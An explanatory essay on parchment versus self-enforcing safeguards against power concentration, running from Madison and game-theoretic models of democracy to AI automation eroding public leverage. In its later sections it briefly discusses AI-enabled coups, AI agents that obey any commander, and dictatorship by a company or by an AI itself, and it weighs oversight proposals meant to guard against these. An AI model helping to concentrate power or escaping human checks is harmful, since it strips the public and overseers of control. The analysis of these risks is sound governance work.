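# Self-enforcing and written safeguards against concentrated power during the AI transition

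## What it means for a safeguard to enforce itself

A safeguard against concentrated power is any arrangement that keeps one person or a small group from ruling everyone else unchecked. Some safeguards consist of words, such as a bill of rights, a law that promises everyone an income, or a company's pledge about how it will use its technology. Others spread out things that people can use, such as shares, votes, weapons, offices and keys. People have long argued over which safeguards last. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes the question more urgent because it may let rulers and owners do without many of the workers, soldiers and officials they now need. While rulers and owners still need these people, the public can bargain for protections. It cannot win them all at once, so it has to judge which ones will still work after its bargaining position has weakened.

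### Madison's parchment barriers

Much of the vocabulary comes from the debate over ratifying the United States Constitution. In *The Federalist 48* (1788), a newspaper essay in favour of ratification, James Madison asked whether it was enough to mark the boundaries between legislature, executive and courts in a constitution and then trust to "these parchment barriers against the encroaching spirit of power". He thought that most of the men who wrote the American state constitutions had relied on such barriers, and that experience had proved them wrong.

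He offered two states as proof. Virginia's constitution declared that the three departments should stay separate. Yet Thomas Jefferson, who had governed the state, reported that its legislature had often decided cases that belonged to the courts and was getting into the habit of directing the executive. Jefferson explained that judges and executive officers were unlikely to resist the legislature because they depended on it for their living, and some of them for their jobs. In Pennsylvania, a council of censors met in 1783 and 1784 to check whether the government had kept to the constitution, and found many breaches. The legislature had passed many laws without first printing the bills for the public to consider, violated trial by jury, and sometimes changed judges' salaries, which the constitution required it to keep fixed.

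Pennsylvania's judges had a written right to a salary, but the legislature that owed them the money was also the body whose excesses they might have to restrain. Madison acknowledged that the war with Britain explained some of the breaches, and two examples chosen by an advocate cannot show how often written limits fail, though they do show how it happens. The people whom the rule protected had no way to penalize the legislature for breaking it.

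In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison wrote that the great security against a gradual concentration of power lay in giving the officers of each department "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. Officers need both. A judge who can strike down a law but whose pay the legislature controls has a strong reason not to do it. Even a judge with every reason to resist the legislature can't do so without the power to hear the case. Madison therefore wanted the officers of each branch to depend as little as possible on the other branches for their appointment and pay. But he never explained why rules about structure should be any more secure than rules about rights, as the legal scholar Daryl Levinson objects in *Parchment and Politics* (2011).

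Madison's complaint in February 1788 concerned the boundaries between branches of government, but by October he had extended it to individual rights. He wrote to Jefferson on 17 October that "overbearing majorities in every State" had repeatedly violated parchment barriers, and that he had seen Virginia's bill of rights violated whenever strong popular opinion opposed it. In this wider sense, a written or parchment safeguard is a right, rule or promise that protects people only if those with power later choose to comply, or if someone makes them. The separation of powers that Madison defended was also written down, so the distinction depends on whether anyone has both the ability and a reason to resist when a powerful party ignores the text.

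### Self-enforcing and self-reinforcing

An arrangement is self-enforcing when no party able to break it gains by breaking it, given how the others would respond. *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (Greif and Laitin, 2004) uses the game-theory version of this definition, in which each participant's behaviour is the best response to what the others do. The definition covers only incentives under present conditions. Greif and Laitin's contribution was to treat whether an arrangement lasts when conditions change as a separate property.

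An arrangement can slowly change features that people take as given when they decide what to do today, such as wealth, military strength and loyalties. Greif and Laitin call these features quasi-parameters. If *q* stands for these features, *R(q)* is the set of outside conditions under which nobody gains by breaking the arrangement. The arrangement is self-enforcing today if today's conditions lie inside *R(q)*. Greif and Laitin call it self-reinforcing if its operation changes *q* in a way that enlarges *R(q)*. If *R(q)* shrinks instead, behaviour may not change for years, until a shock arrives that the arrangement would once have withstood.

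Medieval Genoa had an arrangement that was self-enforcing without being self-reinforcing. Its leading clans had fought for control of the city for decades, most destructively between 1189 and 1194. In 1194 the Holy Roman Emperor, who needed the Genoese navy, used promises and threats to bring them to a settlement. Under it, each year the city hired an outsider, called the podestà, to serve as its military leader, judge and administrator. He brought his own soldiers and judges and was paid a high wage at the end of a successful term.

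The arrangement held mainly because of the podestà's wage. If one clan tried to seize the city, he could use his soldiers to support its rival. Both clans had reason to believe he would, because a clan that had won would have no reason to pay him. The wage also gave him a reason to leave the balance between the clans roughly as he found it. A large committee drawn from the city's neighbourhoods chose each new podestà, which kept any one clan from choosing a friend. As long as the clans were fairly evenly matched, none gained by attacking.

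But every clan still expected to need its weapons one day, so under the podestà's peace the clans went on fortifying their houses, building networks of clients and teaching their members to avenge insults. Families banded together under shared surnames. Meanwhile, trade enriched commoners whom the nobles kept out of politics, and these commoners formed their own faction. Eventually no podestà could maintain the balance of power, and the system collapsed. In Venice, by contrast, the clans expected to unite against any clan that tried to take control, and the city's rules gave every important clan a share of offices and trading gains, regardless of its strength. A Venetian clan therefore had little to gain from arming itself. Clans became less important in politics, and each decade it became harder for one of them to overturn the system.

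An earlier episode within Genoa is more persuasive than the comparison with Venice, because the two cities differed in many ways and Greif and Laitin leave open why they ended up with different institutions. Before 1154 the Genoese clans kept the peace without any pressing threat from outside. Emperor Frederick Barbarossa's attempt to regain control of northern Italy then held them together for a decade. In 1164 troubles in Germany drew him away, and the threat fell back to its low level from before 1154, but this time Genoa sank into civil war. Greif and Laitin argue that the city had grown richer and the clans better armed in the meantime, so the clans no longer kept the peace at that level of threat.

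### Why AI sets a time limit

Unlike Genoa's clans, most people have no soldiers of their own, and much of their protection has come from what rulers need from them. Madison touched on this in his letter to Jefferson, arguing that in a monarchy "the latent force of the nation is superior to that of ...", so a solemn charter can serve as a signal for bringing that force together. This resource is now called leverage, meaning the cost that people can impose on a ruler or owner by withdrawing work, taxes, obedience or votes.

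In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs list the sources of this leverage. People have supplied labour, spent money, served in the armed forces, and played a part in governing that leaders could not replace. Heads of state have also needed a smaller circle of commanders, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, who could turn against them. Automation could weaken both kinds of dependence. A strike has little effect on an owner whose machines do the work, and a soldier cannot refuse an order given to a drone instead.

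The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours notes in *Extreme power concentration* that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Anyone who leads something that large has to persuade many people that it is at least acceptable. Governments also have a financial reason to look after their citizens, since healthier people work more productively, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that automated military forces could make coups more likely.

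This mechanism is still a theoretical argument, and nobody has yet observed a state going through all of it. 80,000 Hours also describes ways power might stay dispersed, for instance if competition between AI companies keeps giving consumers access to better models. This report concerns the AI transition, the period of partial automation in which AI does a growing share of work, administration and fighting but rulers still need many people. How far the transition has already progressed is an empirical question. It matters for the choice of safeguards because the public may have the most leverage near the start.

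One response is to act early. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for a "token tax" on AI, urges governments to pass such taxes before they lose all incentive to look after their citizens. But acting early may not be enough, because a law that people win through strikes and elections may need them again later to defend it. If automation has made both ineffective by then, the public will have used its leverage to win a law it can no longer protect.

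### Four questions for any safeguard

Most real safeguards lie somewhere between purely written and purely self-enforcing, and four questions help to place them. Who loses if someone breaks the safeguard? Can the people who lose act? Whose permission do they need? Does their capacity to act depend on their labour?

Asking who loses and whether they can act helps identify who has Madison's motives and means. The question about permission reveals hidden dependence on the government, because a person whose only remedy is a ruling that the government must carry out is still relying on the government. The question about labour matters because a defence that works only while employers and armies need people will weaken as they stop needing them.

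Three examples of safeguards are a law passed by parliament that entitles every adult to a monthly income, a citizen's share in a large AI company, and a powerful military AI system that runs only if the head of government and the legislature each enter their own cryptographic key.

| | Right to an income | Share in a company | Key held by a rival institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses if someone breaks it? | Every recipient, many of them severely | Shareholders, in proportion to their holdings | The legislature, which loses its say over the system |
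| Can they act? | Yes, by voting, suing or protesting | Yes, by voting their shares, suing or selling | Yes, by withholding the key |
| Whose permission do they need? | Courts must hear them and the government must pay | Courts must uphold the claim, and other shareholders must often agree | Nobody's, as long as the lock works |
| Does their capacity depend on labour? | Largely, where it rests on strikes and taxes | Not directly | Not directly |

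The income looks weakest because the government has to pay it every month and can break the right just by stopping. Recipients would be in much the same position as Pennsylvania's judges, except that they number in the millions and would have to organise. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* makes a similar complaint about AI companies' plans for social contracts drawn up before job losses, which lack "a coalition to enforce them".

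An income scheme can build such a coalition, however. Greif and Laitin use social security as their example. Public pensions help people live longer and give parents less reason to have children to support them in old age. As the population ages, the expected benefits decline, but political support for the scheme rises because more voters depend on it. This is a theoretical argument, not a measured result. The mechanism works through elections, so it protects recipients for as long as rulers have to heed the vote.

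A shareholder receives a return whether or not they have a job, which is a real advantage over a wage during the AI transition. But a share is also a legal claim, and it depends on company law, an honestly kept register and working courts as much as any statutory right does. The people who control the company may issue new shares that dilute the old ones, or keep a special class of stock with extra votes. A citizen with one non-voting share can do little more about this than a citizen with an income entitlement can do about a cut. A pension fund with a tenth of the votes and a board seat can do much more, so its shares are much closer to a self-enforcing safeguard.

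The legislature's key keeps the system off until the legislature consents, so nobody has to win a lawsuit or organise a mass protest to stop it. But the head of government might be able to dismiss the officials who hold the key or cut their pay, which would take away their motive to refuse but not their means, as Jefferson described in Virginia. Engineers might also build a second system without the lock. The rule requiring two keys is itself a written rule, and someone has to notice and object when a government evades it. The executive's need for labour also matters indirectly. If the legislature's authority rests on voters and soldiers whom the executive no longer needs, its refusal may carry less weight, even with the lock in place.

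### Four positions

People who accept that leverage may be running out disagree about how to spend it.

- Those who would put structure first want to spend it on arrangements that give identifiable people the means and the motive to defend them, ahead of any promise.
- Defenders of written rights answer that a public text gives people a common standard to rally around, much as Madison told Congress on 8 June 1789 that "paper barriers" could "rouse the attention of the whole community".
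- Sceptics hold that governments respond to citizens because they need them, and that no safeguard of either kind will long outlast the need.
- Critics of many vetoes warn that every additional party with the power to block a decision may block an urgent one or abuse the power, a fear that Madison himself had about giving the executive an absolute veto over laws.

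## How a democracy can hold together without an outside enforcer

Each of these positions assumes an answer to why a ruler with an army would obey a rule at all. When a company breaks a contract, a court can order it to pay and the state's officers will collect the money, but no higher authority can enforce the law against a government that cancels an election. Judges can't solve this problem on their own because, as Levinson points out, we would still have to explain why people with money and guns listen to judges. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes doubted that any law could bind a sovereign, who can always repeal the laws that trouble him.

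Yet many governments lose elections and leave office. Since the early 1990s, political scientists and economists have used game theory to explain why. In their models the rules are self-enforcing, but the models differ in whose response deters governments from breaking them and in what those people need in order to act.

### A ruler and two groups

Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) treats policing rights as a coordination problem among citizens. His game has a ruler and two groups, A and B. The ruler moves first, and either respects everyone's rights or violates those of A, B or both. Each group sees what he has done, then decides whether to resist or submit without knowing what the other will do. A group that resists suffers some loss whether or not it succeeds. The ruler falls only if both groups resist, so a group that resists alone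 suffers that loss without removing him.

An invented example shows the incentives. The ruler can gain 10 by breaking a rule and seizing property from B, and he loses 50 if the groups topple him. Resisting costs each group 2. If they topple him, B recovers its 10 from his estate, which is part of the 50 he loses. Once he has seized the property, the groups face these outcomes:

| | A stands aside | A resists |
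|---|---|---|
| B submits | A loses nothing, B loses 10 | A loses 2, B loses 10 |
| B resists | A loses nothing, B loses 12 | A loses 2, B loses 2 |

B would resist if A did too, since it would then lose 2 instead of 10. But if B expects A to stand aside, resisting only raises its loss to 12. A does better by standing aside whatever B does, because nobody has taken anything from A. So the ruler seizes the property, B submits and A stands aside, and none of the three can do better by acting differently alone. The ruler can make himself safer still by giving A a share of what he takes, so that A also loses if he falls. This tyranny is self-enforcing by Greif and Laitin's definition, so it can last for the same reasons a good arrangement can.

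A may choose differently if the game repeats every year. If A abandons B now, B has no reason to help when the ruler turns on A. Accepting a loss of 2 this year is worthwhile for A if it prevents a loss of 10 in each later year. In a draft of *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, James Fearon (2006) summarised the theory roughly this way, describing a constitution as an equilibrium in which two groups agree to rebel together if the ruler violates the rights of either. Repetition doesn't guarantee that outcome, though. If A trusts the ruler to keep favouring it, A expects no future loss and has no reason to accept one now to defend B.

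Weingast's theory depends on the groups' ability to coordinate. They have to regard the same acts as violations, and each has to expect the other to respond. A written constitution can help by publicly defining which acts are violations.

The ruler's side of the example reduces to one inequality. Let *g* be what he gains by breaking the rule, *L* what he loses if the groups topple him, and *p* the chance that both resist. Breaking the rule is worth *g* − *pL* to him, so compliance pays when

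*p* > *g* / *L*.

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 50, the threshold is 10/50, or 0.2, so he complies if he thinks the chance of joint resistance is above one in five. Citizens who would resist don't deter him if he thinks they are passive. Changing the gain or the loss moves the threshold. If he finds a safe place of exile and his loss from falling drops to 20, he will break the rule unless he thinks joint resistance is more likely than not.

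In *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, Mittal and Weingast (2013) apply the theory to the early United States. They judge that constitutional democracy there was self-enforcing by about 1800, except over slavery, which kept causing crises. That is a large exception, because enslaved people were in something like B's position throughout, and free Americans could keep a constitution working among themselves for decades while most of them did nothing to defend them.

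The groups in such a game can be the states or provinces of a federation as well as social classes. De Figueiredo and Weingast (1997), in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, describe two dilemmas that every federation faces. The national government may overwhelm the states, and the states may shirk their share of the common effort. Solving one can make the other worse, because states strong enough to resist the national government together may also be strong enough to ignore it. A federation has to solve both at once to survive, so its rules must give officials at each level a reason to comply.

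### Why losers accept defeat

In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), Adam Przeworski asked why a party that loses an election doesn't turn to its supporters in the army. He answered that the party may expect to do better by waiting for the next election than by fighting, even if it doesn't value democracy for its own sake.

Fearon put the argument into a simple formula. Two parties, the rich and the poor, compete for office. The rich win any given election with probability *e*. If either party resorts to violence, the rich win the fight with probability *f*, and whoever wins keeps power for good. Fighting destroys a share *a* of what office is worth from then on. The rich accept elections if *e* is at least (1 − *a*)*f*. The same comparison for the poor puts a ceiling on *e*, and the two together give

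(1 − *a*)*f* ≤ *e* ≤ (1 − *a*)*f* + *a*.

Each party's chance of winning an election has to be reasonably close to its chance of winning a fight, though the gap can be wider if a fight would destroy more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rich control the army and would win a fight 80 per cent of the time. If fighting destroys a quarter of the value of office, both sides accept elections only if the rich win between 60 and 85 per cent of them. If fighting destroys half, the range widens to between 40 and 90 per cent, which allows for evenly balanced elections.

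In Przeworski's account, a party can accept defeat if the winners will leave its members their property and freedom, and will hold another election that it might win. This fits with the compliance inequality if we distinguish between two ways of leaving office. A ruler who falls after breaking the rules should face severe consequences, because they deter him from breaking them, but a ruler who loses an election should face only mild ones. If losing an election means prison, cancelling it keeps the ruler free, so his gain from breaking the rule might rise from 10 to 40. The threshold would then rise from 0.2 to 0.8.

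Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, argue that a constitution also has to lower the stakes of politics for ordinary citizens and powerful elites, and supply focal points, publicly known lines that let people expect one another to resist at the same moment. Lower stakes matter because citizens who think a government threatens their assets and well-being will often support unconstitutional action to stop it, as Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* explains. Limits on what any government may do make such action less tempting.

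The best-known evidence for Przeworski's view is his and Fernando Limongi's 1997 report that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per head than Argentina had in 1975. Przeworski suggested a reason in a model he published in 2005. In the model, everyone is physically insecure without elections, which reduces their enjoyment of whatever they earn. People who already live comfortably gain little from seizing a larger share of the country's income, so the insecurity matters more to them.

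Rich countries may be stable for other reasons, and some of the association between wealth and democracy exists because democracy makes countries richer. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of explanations for the rise and survival of democracy, cites research by Acemoglu and colleagues which found that democratisation raises GDP per head by about 20 per cent. That effect is too small to explain the link between income and democratic survival, because incomes differ many times over between countries. The Gulf states are a more serious complication, because they grew rich on oil and stayed authoritarian. Von Knebel follows the political scientist Carles Boix in attributing this to the kind of wealth they have. Owners who can move their capital abroad have little to fear from voters, since a government that taxes them too heavily will drive that capital away. An oilfield can't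 be moved, so whoever controls it has much more to lose from an election. On this view, income helps democracy mainly when it also reduces how much people stand to lose in an election.

Fearon had a more basic objection. If elections are only a way of taking turns, the parties could instead toss a coin, perhaps weighted to match their chances in a fight. Better still, they could leave one party in office and split the proceeds. Przeworski replied that nobody can write a contract covering everything a government may have to decide, so the parties settle what they can in advance and let control over the rest change hands. Fearon still thought elections a bizarrely elaborate way to randomise. His criticism concerns why anyone would invent elections, so it does little to weaken Przeworski's explanation of why parties keep them.

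### Elections as a public signal

Fearon then asked what elections add. If citizens can frighten a ruler into holding an election, they could presumably frighten him into governing well without one. Fearon (2011), in the published version of *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, answers that citizens see different things. A farmer knows that her own road is full of holes, but she doesn't know whether the government has stolen the road money everywhere or had a bad year in her district. She also doesn't know how many other people are angry.

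The 2006 draft builds the argument in stages. In each period, a ruler divides a fixed sum among the citizens and keeps the remainder. Each citizen can then protest, which takes effort, and the ruler falls if enough do. In the first version, everyone sees the whole division, and citizens can hold the ruler to a fair share. But they can also end up with nothing, because if each expects the others to stay home, protesting alone is pointless and the ruler can take everything indefinitely.

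In the second version, each citizen sees only their own share, and nobody notices a protest below a certain size. Every equilibrium is then a dictatorship in which citizens get nothing. In the third, citizens can't be sure even about their own share, because their welfare depends partly on luck. They would have to rebel sometimes after bad luck, since a ruler who could always blame luck would steal. These rebellions are harmful, and some would punish a ruler who had done nothing wrong.

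Elections help in two ways. First, election dates are public, so if a ruler cancels a vote, everyone learns of it at the same time and knows that everyone else has too. Second, the result combines millions of private judgements of the government into one number. If a ruler loses and stays, everyone can see it, and because he expects them to revolt, he leaves before they have to. With elections, citizens can get as much from the ruler as they could if they watched everything he did.

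A shared signal can deter the invented ruler even if neither group becomes more willing to resist. Suppose each group has a 0.3 chance of being ready to resist. If their readiness depends on separate local grievances, the chance that both resist at once is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. That is below the ruler's threshold of 0.2, so he breaks the rule. If their readiness depends instead on a shared response to a cancelled election, so that either both resist or neither does, the chance that both resist is 0.3 and he complies.

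This account depends on citizens being able to revolt. An electoral calendar can organise an existing threat of revolt, but it can't create one. If no number of protesters could remove the ruler, *p* in the inequality would be zero, and he could stay in office after losing an election. Automated policing could push a country in that direction.

Fearon's signal also works only when the ruler cheats openly, by suspending an election or rigging it blatantly. Helmke and Paine (2022) describe a newer kind of regime change in which governments use strong constitutional institutions to hollow out strong democracies. If a government redraws districts, packs a court and changes the rules for registering parties, all by lawful votes, there may never be a moment when all its opponents agree that it has broken the rules. Some will protest at the first step and others at the fifth. Because the public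 signal is weakest against this method, a careful ruler has good reason to choose it.

### The vote as a lasting promise

The discussion so far has assumed that the rules already exist. In papers published in 2000 and 2001, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson tried to explain why a ruling class would share power in the first place. In their account, the rich govern and the poor want them to redistribute income. The poor usually can't organise well enough to threaten anyone, but occasionally they can, for example in a slump or after a war. The rich could then promise permanently higher taxes on themselves, but the poor have no reason to believe them, because the rich will want to cut the taxes again once the danger has passed.

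In another invented example, the rich promise the poor 10 a year for ten years. The poor could revolt this year but expect to have only one more chance in the next nine. They can count on being paid only in years when they could revolt, so the promise of 100 is worth about 20 to them. If a revolution would bring them 50, they revolt. But if the rich give them the vote, and an elected government would pay them 8 a year, the vote is worth 80 over the ten years. The poor then do better by not revolting, and the rich avoid a revolution that would have destroyed much of what they own.

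In this theory the franchise is a credible commitment, a promise that others can rely on because the promiser would lose by breaking it. The theory implies that a passing threat of revolt gives the rich more reason to extend the vote than a permanent one does. If the poor could revolt every year, the original promise would be worth the full 100, and the rich could keep it without giving up their monopoly on government.

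Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's electoral reform, reportedly said he meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Von Knebel notes that scholars have explained reforms in France, Sweden and Germany the same way.

It's less clear why the promise lasts. A ruling class strong enough to ignore a promise about taxes might be strong enough to take back the vote. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model the rich can also rebel, so democracy survives only while they would lose more from a coup than from the taxes voters impose. Fearon objected that the model doesn't need elections, since a dictator with the median income would choose the same tax rate as the median voter. The objection is fair mathematically, but in practice such a dictator would probably soon grow rich, and the poor would again be relying on a promise.

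The model depends on the rich needing the masses, at least in the sense that they can't risk provoking them. If the rich could easily put down any uprising, they would have nothing to gain by conceding the vote. In related theories the need is more direct. Von Knebel reviews work arguing that leaders extended political rights because they wanted willing soldiers for mass armies, and that most European laws on universal suffrage date from around major wars. Wars were also expensive, and citizens who paid higher taxes demanded the vote in return. In another theory, employers came to depend on educated workers. Von Knebel thinks this theory is weaker at explaining what any single factory owner wanted, because the gains from schooling took decades to arrive and mostly went to other people.

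### How the theories fare against the record

Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 have a half-life of sixteen years. If the failure rate were constant, only a quarter would last 32 years. This is evidence against the view that adopting a good text is enough, and it is consistent with Weingast's argument that a constitution survives only if every party has an interest in respecting it.

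But that reply could become circular. If scholars call a constitution self-enforcing because it survived, and say that those that failed must have lacked the quality, then no record could prove them wrong. The theory needs conditions that scholars can check before they know how long a constitution will last. Low stakes and clear focal points are two such conditions. Weingast and his co-authors also point to rules that stop a majority from doing whatever it likes. Rodriguez and Weingast (2025), in *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules*, answer the complaint that such rules are undemocratic by arguing that they may help a constitution survive. A powerful minority that expects a majority to ruin it has a strong reason to overturn the system first.

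Von Knebel thinks it unlikely that fear of revolution was the main force behind modern democracy. Countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic, and Libyans, who owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, still needed NATO's air power to remove Muammar Gaddafi. Defenders of the revolution theory answer that a revolt can deter a ruler even if it would fail, as long as it would be hard to suppress. Gun ownership is also a poor test of these models, which depend on whether people act together, and a general strike can threaten a government without guns. Even so, the evidence on war and suffrage suggests that rulers often gave people the vote because they wanted something from them, a motive these models leave out.

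Elections may have emerged without pressure from ordinary people. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016) presents a model in which elections emerge as a way for ruling elites to share power, with no threat of rebellion from citizens, no redistribution and no ability to make binding commitments. The paper reports that the data support the model's predictions about democratisation. If the model is right, competitive elections could survive even if the public lost its leverage, but they might then protect only the elites who compete in them, much as the early American constitution protected free citizens better than it protected the people they enslaved.

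In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) shows why even an autocrat might want supporters who can bring him down. A leader fighting for power has to promise rewards to his supporters, but they know he may not need them once he has won. He can make his promises believable by organising them into a court where they can share what they know and turn on him together. He accepts this check on his power because it brings him the additional supporters he needs to win.

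Lower-level officials can also check a ruler. In *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, Dragu and Polborn (2013) study administrators whom a ruler asks to violate rights. One official who refuses is easy to replace, but a ruler whose officials all refuse can't carry out the policy. Each official therefore has to guess what the others will do, just as the two groups of citizens did. The value of *p* may depend less on crowds in the capital than on a few thousand police officers and clerks, as long as the ruler needs them to carry out his orders.

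## The case for putting structure first

A ruler who needs police officers and clerks to carry out his orders has to worry that they will refuse. People who would put structure first start from the possibility that he will stop needing them. Their argument has four steps:

1. Rulers and companies keep inconvenient promises as long as breaking them would cost more than it gains.
2. AI will lower that cost by weakening people's leverage.
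3. People who hold assets or a veto can defend themselves by using what they hold, so their protection fades more slowly.
4. The public should therefore use its leverage now to spread ownership and decision-making power, and bargain for promises with whatever is left.

The hypothetical ruler gains 10 by breaking a rule and loses 50 if he falls. If automation lowers the chance of joint resistance from 0.3 to 0.1, his expected loss drops from 15 to 5, so he breaks the rule even though its wording is the same. If a rival institution also holds a key he needs and would stop him six times out of ten, his expected gain drops from 10 to 4. That is less than his expected loss of 5, so he complies again. This assumes people are as likely to topple him for a failed attempt as for a successful one.

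The key makes the attempt less likely to succeed, so it needs less help from the crowd than a promise does, but it still needs some. If the chance of resistance fell to 0.05, his expected loss would be only 2.5 and he would make the attempt. If nobody were left to punish him for trying, only a lock that never failed would stop him.

The second step is a cautious forecast. Von Knebel says that modern democracies arose and lasted under an unusual set of conditions, which may not hold in future.

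### An outside check on AI companies

Andrew Hall, a political economist who has helped Meta design oversight of its content moderation, applied this reasoning to AI companies in *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026). Anthropic had just published a revised constitution for its AI model, Claude. Under it, Claude should not help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Hall admired the values but called the document "enlightened absolutism, written down" because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it at will.

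Hall compared Anthropic to Frederick the Great, the eighteenth-century king of Prussia, who believed in religious tolerance and a free press. Nothing bound Frederick's successors to his values, and Anthropic could also change leaders or be bought by another company. Two of OpenAI's founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, made a similar argument in 2017 when they warned Elon Musk against "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to", an objection that applied whatever Musk intended.

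As a first step, Hall proposed that Anthropic set up an outside board of five to seven members whose only task would be to prevent a dictatorship by the company, a government or the AI itself. A contract would guarantee the board access to safety evaluations, deployment decisions and internal deliberations. The board could also delay any deployment by 90 days pending an independent review, if its members voted to do so or employees submitted a structured petition. Hall also thought an independent trust or an insurer with audit rights could enforce such limits, as long as Anthropic could not dismiss the enforcer or rewrite the contract alone.

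Hall wanted the limits in place early, because a company may be too powerful to accept them once its systems can outthink its regulators. A company that feared losing ground to its rivals could promise to submit to outside review once OpenAI and Google DeepMind did the same. Hall acknowledged that no outside body yet has the technical competence to evaluate the most advanced models. He also said that he probably rates catastrophic risk lower than most of the people who wrote Claude's constitution do.

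A 90-day delay in releasing a model would hurt a company that makes its money from releases. It would do much less to restrain a company that kept its best model for its own use, which is one way a company might come to dominate everyone else. Any company subject to the delay would also remain the only one with the model during that time.

### Keeping people useful and capture expensive

Hall wants to constrain the people who run AI companies, while Drago and Laine want to slow the loss of leverage, as they argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The name comes from the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil or minerals can neglect their citizens because they don't depend on taxing citizens' work. Drago and Laine expect that AI that can do most human work will give powerful people the same freedom.

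Prichard, Salardi and Segal, in *ICTD Research In Brief 12*, reran earlier statistical tests with better data on government revenue and found support for a political resource curse. This makes the comparison between income from AI and income from oil more credible, but it can't show that the two will have the same effect.

*The Intelligence Curse* proposes averting catastrophes, diffusing AI and democratising institutions. Drago and Laine put safety technology first because they fear that a disaster would lead governments to centralise control of AI. If laboratories screened orders for synthetic DNA and programmers rewrote insecure software, for example, governments would have less reason to centralise control. To diffuse AI, developers would build tools that help people work instead of replacing them, and people and small firms would run models on their own hardware and train them on their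 own knowledge. Eventually each person might have AI agents that act on their judgement and earn an income for them. To democratise institutions, governments would reform campaign finance and speed up courts and legislatures, so that an executive using AI can't outpace them.

Drago and Laine don't expect institutional reform to be stable by itself, so they want people to stay economically useful for as long as possible, though they concede this can't last forever. They also allow for written protections, such as a constitutional duty on governments to meet basic needs. Their approach is in some tension with Hall's, since a board that can delay releases can also delay the spread of AI to the public.

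The argument for structure also applies to coups. If AI agents obeyed whoever commanded them, a plotter would not need the officers whose professional norms now help protect a government. The proposed answer is to keep institutions hard to capture by other means. Several people might have to approve any drastic action, developers might build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders even from their operators, and auditors might check those systems so that nobody could take them over in secret.

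### Two conditions for structure to work

All of these proposals depend on rules that a powerful party might ignore or rewrite, so Levinson's objection to Madison applies to them. A government that can discard a right may also be able to discard the arrangement meant to protect it. Levinson sets out two conditions that a structural safeguard must meet.

He calls one condition incentive compatibility, which means that the people who receive power must want to use it for its intended purpose. The members of Hall's board would have to want to stop a dangerous deployment even if they admired the company or hoped to work for it. The other condition is institutional stability, which means that the arrangement giving them power must survive opponents who dislike the results. The board would fail this test if the company could abolish it after one unwelcome decision.

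Levinson argues that Madison's design often fails because officials lack the incentives it relies on. Madison expected ambitious officials in each branch to check the other branches. But members of Congress gain more by getting results for their voters than by guarding Congress's powers. During and after the New Deal, Congress handed much of its authority to executive agencies. Since the Second World War, it has largely left presidents to decide when to go to war. A senator who favours a war has little reason to object when a president starts it without asking Congress.

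The same problem could affect a legislature that holds a cryptographic key to a military AI system. If the head of government's party controls the legislature, its members may use the key to authorize an operation because they also want it to go ahead. A key held by the opposition would be a better check, since its members would have more to lose if the government used the system to stay in power.

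### Why an institution might outlast a promise

Levinson still thinks structure can be useful, and he offers several mechanisms that could make an institution hard to remove, even for people who dislike its decisions.

One reason a political structure can last is that it is hard to replace. Groups that disagree about policy still benefit from a settled way to resolve their disagreements, and if they destroy it they must negotiate a new one or fight. People also put effort into working through the institutions they have. An advocacy group that has spent years building legal expertise has a reason to defend independent courts, because much of that expertise would be useless without them.

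Institutions can also last because rivals expect to need them. Two parties that take turns in government may both preserve an independent court, since each will want its protection when out of power. Some institutions strengthen their own supporters, as when a voting rule puts politicians in office who then defend it. This is close to what Greif and Laitin mean by self-reinforcing. Habit helps too, because people who have long lived with an arrangement may find it hard to imagine another.

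But promises can last for the same reasons. American homeowners fiercely defend the tax deduction for mortgage interest without needing a seat on a board. Levinson therefore offers a further reason to expect institutions to last longer, which is that they make many decisions. He imagines a university faculty split into two camps that can't agree on any single appointment. They might still accept an appointments committee, because each camp expects to win some of its decisions and neither can predict them all. A camp that loses today would have much more reason to keep the committee than to respect a standing promise that always favoured the other camp.

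The American record gives this idea limited support. Congress still has two chambers, and the terms of office for presidents, senators and representatives have barely changed. But the balance of power between Congress and the president has shifted greatly, and the ban on an official national religion has held since the Bill of Rights. Levinson finds it credible that structure has been more durable overall, but acknowledges that constitutional scholars have never thoroughly demonstrated this.

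His most detailed example is the protection of slavery before the Civil War. Southern slaveholders doubted that a written right to own people would restrain a hostile northern majority, so they relied on their share of seats in the federal government. They had expected the South's population to grow faster than the North's, but by the late 1850s the North had more than twice as many white inhabitants. Their remaining hope was the Senate, where, under a rule that accompanied the Missouri Compromise, the two sections had equal numbers of senators and new states entered the Union in pairs. The rule lasted about three decades, partly because it also assured the North that slaveholders would not take over national politics. It collapsed in the 1850s, after California joined as a free state and the South ran out of viable territory for new slave states.

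In 1861 Congress proposed an amendment that would have barred it from abolishing slavery in a state. Southerners dismissed it, though they had been much more receptive to an earlier package of supposedly unamendable guarantees for slavery in the territories. Levinson calls his reading of the episode speculative, and nobody can know how long a written right would have lasted in place of the Senate rule. The example also shows that a veto protects those who hold it. Enslaved people had no senators, and the rule worked against them for as long as it held.

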